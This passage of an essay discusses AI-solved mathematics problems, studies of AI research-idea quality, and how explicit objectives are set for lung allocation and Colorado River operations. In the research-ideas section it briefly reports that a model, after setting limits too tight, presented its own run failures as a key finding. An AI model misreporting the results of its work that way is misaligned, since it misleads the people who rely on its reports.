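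Gowers, a Fields medallist, agrees that there is a crisis but didn't sign. He describes a spectrum of mathematicians, from those who solve problems in order to understand to those who understand in order to solve problems, and he doesn't want to tell the second kind that their temperament is wrong. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, also declined to sign. He most loves solving hard problems and being the first to do so, according to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026). He loses that if a machine solves them first. A problem can therefore become worth less to the person working on it while its solution stays just as useful to everyone else.

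In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind disputes the fourth step. He argues that what counts as understanding has changed before, and that mathematicians already accept proofs no individual can fully absorb, such as the classification of finite simple groups, which runs to thousands of pages. Interpreting what an AI produces may likewise take a community of mathematicians. The comparison is imperfect, because each part of that classification had at least one author who understood it when writing it.

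Attacking famous problems also has advantages. Mathematicians agreed that these problems mattered before any AI company had a stake in the answer, so a company that solves one can't have picked an easy target to impress people. Many other results may also depend on them. For example, mathematicians had proved many theorems by assuming that the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are spread out, is true. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for OpenAI's October results, but has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in them could do all sorts of new things. He also mocks a complaint by the Association for Human Mathematics that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done", imagining Hardy saying the same to the self-taught genius Ramanujan.

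*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI, or people with heavy AI assistance, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. The closest comparison djbinder can find is with professional Go players, but they can still compete with one another however strong the machines become, while a theorem only needs to be proved once. AI can also do more than find counterexamples, which made up only 78 of OpenAI's 372 results by Leech and colleagues' count. But these counts don't show how much the solutions were worth.

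A research result can be significant without being very original or useful. Leech and colleagues called the significance of one of OpenAI's October results, a partial version of the Riemann hypothesis, unprecedented, but they quoted a view that its originality was "nothing much" and found no practical use. Four other papers in the same release cite it. On 20 November, about six weeks later, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and internal Claude models proved the full hypothesis. The partial result then lost much of its value as a theorem, though its method might still be useful elsewhere.

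The October release also complicates the complaint about famous problems, because only 90 of OpenAI's 372 problems were on an AI-generated list of the 500 most important open problems. Most of the others were presumably of interest to a few specialists. The medallists' worry about mass production seems more relevant to these than their worry about famous problems, and the remedy is different. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops and conferences on understanding major AI results. Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, proposes in *If math is more than proof* (2026) that universities reward new and compelling "motivated explanations" much as they have rewarded new proofs.

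The disagreement comes down to whether, in ten years, people will understand more mathematics than they would have without AI. Nobody can know that yet. It would help to take a sample of AI proofs and check, after a few years, how many have an explanation that graduate students can follow.

### How well AI picks research ideas

People had posed the problems in all these cases. The best-known evidence on whether AI can find good questions by itself comes from two linked experiments led by Chenglei Si at Stanford. In 2024 his team asked 49 experts on language technology to write research ideas and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate others on the same topics. Seventy-nine experts reviewed the ideas without knowing which were the AI's, and rated the AI's ideas as more novel, at 5.64 on a ten-point scale compared with 4.84 for the human ideas.

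A year later, Si's team randomly assigned 43 researchers either an AI idea or a human one. Each spent more than 100 hours carrying it out and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed blind. Scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ones, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. Reviewers of the original proposals had judged how promising the ideas were without seeing the flaws that appear when somebody tries them.

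That model is now old, and findings of this kind go out of date quickly. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 newer models and found that 44 per cent had expired, meaning that a fifth or less of the original effect remained. Most of the expired findings described mistakes that newer models no longer make. Findings about preferences and judgement lasted longer, and models' tendency to favour their own output had grown stronger.

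A newer blind test suggests that models have improved much more at designing studies than at choosing questions. *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* (杨, 2026) reports that the group Free Systems compared models with the published research of Jim Snyder, a leading scholar of political economy. Evaluators preferred GPT-4's study designs to Snyder's 9 per cent of the time, and GPT-6.2 Astra's 93 per cent of the time. On the choice of question, no OpenAI model reached 50 per cent, and only Anthropic's Fable 5.1 clearly beat him. The test covers one scholar in one field, and because Snyder is unusually good, a model that loses to him may still choose better questions than most researchers do.

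In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on Epoch AI's own work and found that the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. This finding is compatible with the Free Systems result, although the two seem at first to be opposites. Free Systems compared plans on paper, whereas some of Epoch's tasks required running the experiment, and a direction can be promising without being better than a leading scholar's.

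Models also have trouble recognising which of their findings matter. In one of Epoch's pilot experiments, GPT-6 Astra set limits too tight for the models it was testing to finish, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. A follow-up in November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its staff, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

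Giving AI agents more time and other agents to work with hasn't yet made them very inventive. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to discover a training method as good as one that people had recently published. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing, the best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the published method's gain, though the test covered only one method. In a much larger trial, 936 agents from 35 laboratories shared a server for 12 weeks, wrote 936 studies and reviewed one another's work. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, reports that the agents checked work reliably when they ran the code but had few new ideas. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports the same pattern. People had set the agents' research topics, which may have limited the agents' originality.

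If AI could judge the worth of research questions as reliably as Lean checks proofs, a search could look for good questions the way FunSearch looked for collections of cards. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) gives some idea of how far AI is from doing this. In the study, 6,749 scientists rated ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Automated judges, including the most advanced models, agreed only weakly with the scientists. A small model trained on the scientists' ratings did up to 27 per cent better than the leading models and came close to the consistency of human peer reviewers.

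An evaluator like that could soon be good enough to use in a search, but it would reproduce the scientists' preferences. They favoured ideas that resembled their own, and they cared more about whether an idea was likely to be true than whether it was new. A search that maximised their approval would tend to propose safe and familiar projects. In the worked example, it would find many more problems like Y and very few like X.

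## Who has the authority to set objectives

A research funder can ignore a model trained on scientists' ratings if it dislikes the model's preferences. Public bodies have less freedom because the law sets their aims. But laws usually set several aims without ranking them, which is a problem when someone wants a computer to pursue them.

In England, councils must give "reasonable preference" for social housing to homeless people, people in overcrowded homes and people with medical needs, among others. The law doesn't specify how much preference. A housing officer can compare two families without stating a rule, but a program that ranks 3,000 families needs point values for a missing bedroom and a bad hip.

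### Why laws leave their aims vague

In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that officials seldom settle their values before they choose a policy, and that they couldn't do so. One of his examples is an official who has to move tenants out of buildings due for demolition. The official wants to empty the buildings quickly, find the tenants suitable housing, avoid friction in the districts that receive them, and rely on persuasion where possible. The official has no good answer to how much each aim matters in general, but can choose between two actual plans, one a month faster and the other with better flats. That choice decides whether the better flats are worth the extra month.

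People can agree on a plan while disagreeing about its purpose. Lindblom pointed out that liberals in Congress supported extending old-age insurance because they wanted stronger federal welfare programmes, while conservatives supported it because they wanted to reduce union demands for private pensions. A vote on the purpose of pensions might have split them. Lindblom also argued that agreement on a policy is the only practicable test of whether it is correct. That goes too far, because people who had no part in the agreement may have good reasons to object.

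The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called such deals *incompletely theorised agreements* in 1995. People can all vote to protect an endangered species even if some think humans owe something to nature, some think the species keeps an ecosystem stable, and others think it might yield a medicine. They can also agree on an abstract phrase, such as "reasonable" or "in the public interest", and leave officials and judges to work out what it covers. Sunstein thought this sensible for people who will keep disagreeing but have to live under the same law. No side has to lose an argument about fundamentals, and the meaning of the phrase can change as opinions change.

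The drawback is that somebody has to decide later what the phrase means. Officials who do this case by case work slowly, and people can appeal against each decision, but an optimiser must be given a full definition before it starts.

### Buying a policy along with the software

Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger, two professors at Berkeley, argued in *Procurement as Policy* (2019) that American agencies often let their suppliers supply that answer. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

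1. Building a machine-learning system involves policy choices, such as what to predict and which kind of mistake is worse.
2. When an agency makes comparable choices by regulation, it normally has to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons.
3. Agencies treat software as a purchase, and the rules on purchasing are mainly about price, competition and delivery.
4. So the supplier's choices can become public policy without any official having considered them.

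If a council buys a program to rank housing applicants and keeps the supplier's default settings, say 50 points for overcrowding and 30 for a medical need, the supplier has decided what "reasonable preference" means. English councils must publish the scheme they use, which makes this harder to do unnoticed, but many buyers of software have no such duty. Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to recognise these settings as policy, bring in enough expertise to understand them, and open them to the public. They also want *contestable design*, their term for systems that show users the choices built into them and let users challenge those choices.

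The argument depends most on its fourth step, which is about what officials notice. Some agencies write their own objectives into contracts. Amsterdam's officials debated at length what would make Smart Check fair, but the aim of scoring every applicant was settled before the city's elected councillors heard of the pilot. So an agency that designs its own system can also skip public debate.

Other scholars think explicit objectives make officials easier to hold to account. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), Sunstein, Jon Kleinberg and two colleagues argued that algorithms force people to be specific and so expose trade-offs between competing values. A housing officer who quietly favours families with children leaves little evidence, but anyone who reads the council's points table can see that overcrowding counts for more than illness.

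This reply is persuasive if outsiders can read the table and somebody with the power to change it has to defend it. Using a table also has a drawback, which Sunstein's earlier work helps to explain. Two councillors who agreed on "reasonable preference" may fall out over scores of 50 and 30 points, because each can see from the numbers what they conceded. Whether that risk is worth taking probably depends on whether the decision can go ahead without an agreement. A donated lung lasts only hours outside the body, so the people offering it need rules that settle at once who comes first.

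### Points for a lung

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the American rules on which patient gets the first offer of a donated organ. A federal regulation requires it to seek the best use of organs, avoid wasted organs and futile transplants, give patients access, and place organs efficiently. The regulation does not specify how much weight each aim should get.

Under the previous rules for lungs, patients within a zone around the donor's hospital came before those outside it and were ranked by a score based on medical urgency and expected survival. A patient a mile outside the zone could miss out on a lung that went to a much less sick patient a mile inside it. *Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Alcorn, 2019) reports that OPTN's board decided in December 2018 to replace such boundaries for every organ with *continuous distribution*. Distance from the donor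 now changes a patient's score gradually and is counted together with the other factors.

To find out how much each attribute should count, OPTN asked both its committees and members of the public to compare attributes in pairs. It used the *analytic hierarchy process*, which turns these judgements into weights. OPTN (2020) lists comparisons such as medical urgency against survival after the transplant, and a candidate's biology against better access for children. It also reports priorities by demographic group.

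Suppose someone says that urgency matters twice as much as survival, and survival twice as much as efficiency. To be consistent, they should say that urgency matters four times as much as efficiency, and the weights would be 57, 29 and 14 per cent. If they say three times instead, a common method is to multiply each attribute's ratios together, take the cube root (since there are three attributes), and scale the results to add up to 100:

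urgency: ∛(1 × 2 × 3) = 1.82
survival: ∛(½ × 1 × 2) = 1.00
efficiency: ∛(⅓ × ½ × 1) = 0.55

This gives 54, 30 and 16 per cent, a compromise among three slightly inconsistent answers. With this method, people may compare urgency with efficiency in the abstract, which is the weakness swing weighting was meant to correct.

The comparisons informed the weights but did not determine them. Valapour, a researcher at the registry that runs the simulations for OPTN, writes that several rounds of preference analysis put candidate biology at 15 per cent and patient access at 20 per cent. The lung committee then wanted to know more about how different weights on urgency, survival and efficiency would affect patients. In the simulations, every set of weights reduced waiting-list deaths, by 36 to 47 per cent, and the reduction was larger when efficiency had less weight.

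Each simulation takes time, so the committee could try only a few sets of weights that way. Bertsimas, who had worked on Boston's school timetable, and colleagues at MIT trained a model on simulated results to predict the effects of new weights quickly. An optimiser could then search for weights that improved one outcome while keeping others at acceptable levels. The committee still had to decide whether to accept the trade-offs this search revealed.

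The score took effect in March 2023. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* gives the weights before and after the board's November 2025 change.

| Part of the score | What earns points | Original weight | Revised weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting-list survival | A low chance of surviving a year without a transplant | 25% | 23.6% |
| Post-transplant outcomes | A good chance of surviving five years with one | 25% | 23.6% |
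| Candidate biology | A blood type, immune system or height that makes donors hard to find | 15% | 14.2% |
| Patient access | Being under 18, or having donated an organ | 25% | 23.6% |
| Placement efficiency | Being close to the donor | 10% | 15% |

The percentages understate how much efficiency counts for most adults on the list. These adults have never donated an organ, so they get no points for patient access and compete for the other 75. For them, efficiency originally made up 10 of those 75 points, or 13 per cent, and it now makes up almost 20 per cent.

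*Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), a review of early results, reports more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list under the new score. OPTN still had to adjust the weights within months. Neeraj Sinha, who commented on the 2025 change, recalls that soon after March 2023, transplants for patients with blood type O fell unexpectedly. Simulations had underestimated the effect of dropping a rule that favoured patients with the same blood type as the donor. OPTN raised the points for blood type that September, and transplants for these patients recovered.

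### One number, changed in November

A score ranks patients, but a coordinator with a lung on ice may skip down the list to a hospital likely to accept it. In October 2025 the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees OPTN, reported that more lungs had been going to patients out of order since the score was introduced. An HRSA official told the lung committee that about 15 per cent of lungs went out of sequence in 2024. The board asked the committee to consider giving more weight to nearness to the donor, which might shorten journeys and put fewer hospitals near the top of each list.

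OPTN (2025) summarises the committee's meeting on 17 November. In simulations, the option with a 15 per cent weight cut the typical journey by about 100 nautical miles and reduced the median number of hospitals in the first 25 places from 16 under the existing rules to 14. Deaths on the waiting list rose slightly, but chance could explain the increase. Short patients, who are more often women, already had less chance of a transplant, and their chance might fall slightly further.

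Several members doubted that the weights were causing the problem. One calculated that going through the first 20 patients could take at least 11 hours, because the hospitals have an hour to answer the first notification and then half an hour for each patient. The distance to the hospitals would not change that delay. Members also noted that out-of-sequence placements had been falling for two months without any change to the score. Twelve voted to leave the score unchanged and keep monitoring. When asked which option they would choose if they had to, nine picked the 15 per cent weight and three abstained.

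Three days later the board adopted that fallback as an emergency measure by 30 votes to 2, according to the meeting summary in OPTN (2025). The other four parts of the score now share 85 points instead of 90, so each shrinks to 85/90 of its previous value.

Such a small change can reverse the order of two patients. Suppose a distant patient has 50 of the original 90 points and 30 per cent of the points for efficiency, while a nearer patient has 46 and 65 per cent. Under the original weights, the distant patient leads by 53 to 52.5. Under the revised ones, with the same share of the efficiency points, the nearer patient leads by 53.2 to 51.7. (The board also changed how points fall with distance, which this leaves out.)

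The revised weights were in force by May 2026, and the public could comment on them until 3 July, according to HRSA's *May 2026 update* (2026). They lapse a year after taking effect unless the board adopts, amends or replaces them. A patient who had nearly died waiting for a transplant wrote to object that the board had ignored its own experts and asked the public only afterwards. Sinha thought the six months between the vote and the change showed there had been no emergency.

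Both sides of the argument over explicit weights can use this case. Objectors could name exactly what each group had lost, down to blood type's fall from 5 points to 4.72. They couldn't have done that if the rule had been "reasonable preference". The explicit weights also made the policy easy to change. In 2020 OPTN invited the public to compare its aims pair by pair, and in 2025 the board could override part of the result by editing a percentage. The board had the legal authority to do so and a real problem to address, since patients whom the score ranks first gain little from their rank if coordinators skip them. But its own committee, which knew most about lungs, had told it that the evidence didn't yet support this remedy.

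Lungs are still the only organ allocated by continuous distribution. HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) says the agency told OPTN to pause work on the system until it had dealt with out-of-sequence placement. In early 2026, just over seven years after the board chose continuous distribution for every organ, the committees for the other organs still had no authority to finish setting their own weights.

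### A river with more claims than water

Unlike patients waiting for a lung, who have no legal right to the next one, claimants to the Colorado River's water have legal rights, some of them a century old. The river supplies about 40 million people in seven American states, as well as 30 tribes, part of Mexico and nearly 5.5 million acres of farmland.

A 1922 compact allotted 7.5 million acre-feet a year to the four Upper Basin states (Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming) and the same amount to the three Lower Basin states (Arizona, California and Nevada). An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre a foot deep. A later treaty promised Mexico 1.5 million, for a total of 16.5 million. Alexander (2018) explains in *Searching for a Robust Operation of Lake Mead* that the negotiators had looked at unusually wet years, when an average of 16.4 million acre-feet flowed past the main measuring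 point. From 2016 to 2025 the average was 12.1 million.

The federal government stores the water in two reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, which is downstream of it. Its long-standing criteria for running them were vague about what to do when both were low, which didn't matter while they were full. It became a problem when drought set in after 2000, and in 2007 the states agreed on a set of guidelines, after people had worked through hundreds of possibilities by hand. Those guidelines expire in 2026.

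For the replacement, the Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the dams, used an evolutionary search. Alexander had already tried one on Lake Mead in a thesis. That search adjusted 14 numbers, such as the lake levels that trigger cuts, scored each policy on eight objectives, and ended with 751 efficient policies. RiverWare User Group's *CRSS Modeling Enhancements to Support Long-Term Planning in the Colorado River Basin* (2023), a set of slides from the bureau, describes a far bigger search. For each of about ten ways of running the two lakes, the search tried 5,000 to 7,000 policies from each of five starting points and tested every policy against eight possible sequences of river flow. Each way of running the lakes therefore took at least 200,000 simulations and produced between 200 and 800 efficient policies.

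### A tool that anyone could use

The bureau put these policies into a public website where anybody could design a policy and compare it with the others, rather than presenting them to the states as a menu. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operations Exploration Web Tool* offers up to 48 combinations of rules for releasing water from Lake Powell and delivering it to the Lower Basin. (Slides from 2025 list 56, from seven rules for releases and eight for deliveries.) For instance, a user might cut deliveries in steps as Lake Mead falls, or gradually as the two lakes' combined storage falls, and then set dozens of levels and volumes.

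The tool tests strategies against more than 8,000 combinations of river flow, demand and starting conditions, and nobody has to estimate how likely each one is. A strategy is *robust* if it performs acceptably across many of them, and users decide what counts as acceptable. Someone who runs a power station at Lake Powell might require the lake to stay high enough to drive the turbines, while a farmer in Arizona might require water cuts to stay below a certain size. They can rank the strategies in opposite orders from the same results.

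All strategies on the site were anonymous. Smith and Bonham (2025) explain in *The Colorado River Basin Post-2026 Operations Exploration Tool* that the computer-generated strategies provided "cover" for those that people designed. A negotiator could therefore test a concession without revealing it. Conservation groups, the National Park Service and the Fish and Wildlife Service used the tool to prepare their formal submissions.

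People entered more than 500 strategies between December 2023 and March 2026. The bureau did not treat use of the site as formal input, but it drew on the results when it developed its alternatives, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations Final EIS* (2026), the environmental impact statement that American law requires before such a decision. This form of generate-and-select was much more open than Boston's, since outsiders could write options as well as comment on them.

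The seven states still did not agree. The Fence Post's *Feds plot new plan for the Colorado River’s next 10 years* reports that the Lower Basin wanted mandatory cuts in both basins. The Upper Basin replied that its users already get less water in years with little snow, and that operations should follow the river's actual supply rather than demand. The Secretary of the Interior brought all seven governors together several times, without success.

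### What the government decided

In 2023 the bureau expected to adopt operating rules that would last about 20 years. The preferred option in the final impact statement of July 2026 was instead a ten-year decision framework with no fixed operating rules. The framework consists of principles, outer limits and a procedure for writing new rules, normally every two years. For example, releases from Lake Powell must stay between 5 and 12 million acre-feet a year, and cuts to the three Lower Basin states may not exceed 3 million. The Secretary adopted the framework on 21 August. The Department of the Interior's *Decision Framework for Colorado River Guidelines* (2026) states that the department is not adopting specific volumes of shortage or deciding how to share them. Agreements among the states take priority, and if there are none, the Secretary decides within the law.

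Lindblom thought officials do better with small steps that they can correct than with a comprehensive plan. Two-year rules are small steps of this kind on a river whose flow nobody can forecast, but they give less certainty to cities and farmers who plan decades ahead. The framework does rank one aim above the others. Under its principles, critical federal infrastructure "must be protected", whereas the rules "should" prioritise consensus.

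The first two-year rules, released the same day, cut deliveries to the Lower Basin states by 1.25 million acre-feet a year, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026). The three states had proposed a way to share a cut of that size. The table compares their proposal with the *priority system*, under which holders of the newest rights lose water first. The second column applies the shares that the impact statement assumes for later years.

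| State | Cut under the states' proposal (acre-feet) | Cut under the priority system (acre-feet, approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 760,000 | 1,161,000 |
| California | 440,000 | 0 |
| Nevada | 50,000 | 89,000 |
| **Total** | **1,250,000** | **1,250,000** |

For Arizona, the difference between the columns is about 400,000 acre-feet a year. The web tool would give both columns the same score because, as Smith and Bonham note, it leaves out how shortages are shared among users. It also doesn't let users order cuts in the Upper Basin, which was the main dispute between the two basins.

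### What the tool could settle

The tool and its underlying models could show what would be lost under each plan. The table shows how the bureau's five active alternatives performed in the driest futures it modelled, in which the river carries less than 10 million acre-feet a year. If Lake Powell falls below 3,490 feet, Glen Canyon Dam can't generate electricity and must release water through outlets that may not withstand long use, so the bureau checks how often the lake stays above 3,500 feet.

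| Alternative | Largest cut to the Lower Basin and Mexico (million acre-feet a year) | Months with Lake Powell above 3,500 feet |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum operational flexibility | 4.0 | 87% |
| Enhanced coordination | 3.0 | 72% |
| Preferred framework, as modelled | 3.6 | 62% |
| Supply driven | 2.1 | 35% |
| Basic coordination | 1.48 | 20% |

None of these plans protects the dam in such a drought without deep cuts. Even the three most protective leave Lake Mead below 975 feet, near the level at which Hoover Dam is at risk, in about half the months or more. Findings like these can end some arguments. The bureau also modelled the separate proposals that the Upper and Lower Basins made in 2024 and concluded that neither was an adequate basis for running both reservoirs together.

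But 62 per cent is better than 87 only to someone who cares about the larger cuts or smaller releases that come with 87, and the model can't determine how much anyone should care. In its 2023 slides, the bureau listed the lack of an agreed way to balance priorities as one of the basin's main difficulties. A simulation also can't settle the states' legal dispute over how much water the compact requires Lake Powell to release. Only a court, Congress or the states themselves can do that.

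The tool did not necessarily fail. The states reached agreement in 2007 with cruder methods, but they had much more water to share. Nobody can rerun the negotiations without the tool, and it may have helped in ways that left no public record, such as leading a state to drop a hopeless proposal. Its designers could have included each state's losses, which might have helped the negotiators find trades, or might have started the legal quarrel earlier and made people stop using the site.

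The states' positions also depended on what would happen if they failed to agree. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, people accept almost any offer when the fallback is bad enough. Here the fallback was a decision by the Secretary, and each state had to guess what it would be. California offered to give up 440,000 acre-feet that it would have kept under the priority system as the bureau modelled it. It may have feared a less favourable ruling or a long lawsuit, or valued good relations with Arizona. Negotiators found that option by bargaining over something the search had left out. In the bureau's example schedule, the states' next chance to agree on rules for the whole river comes in May 2028, when recommendations for the following two years are due.
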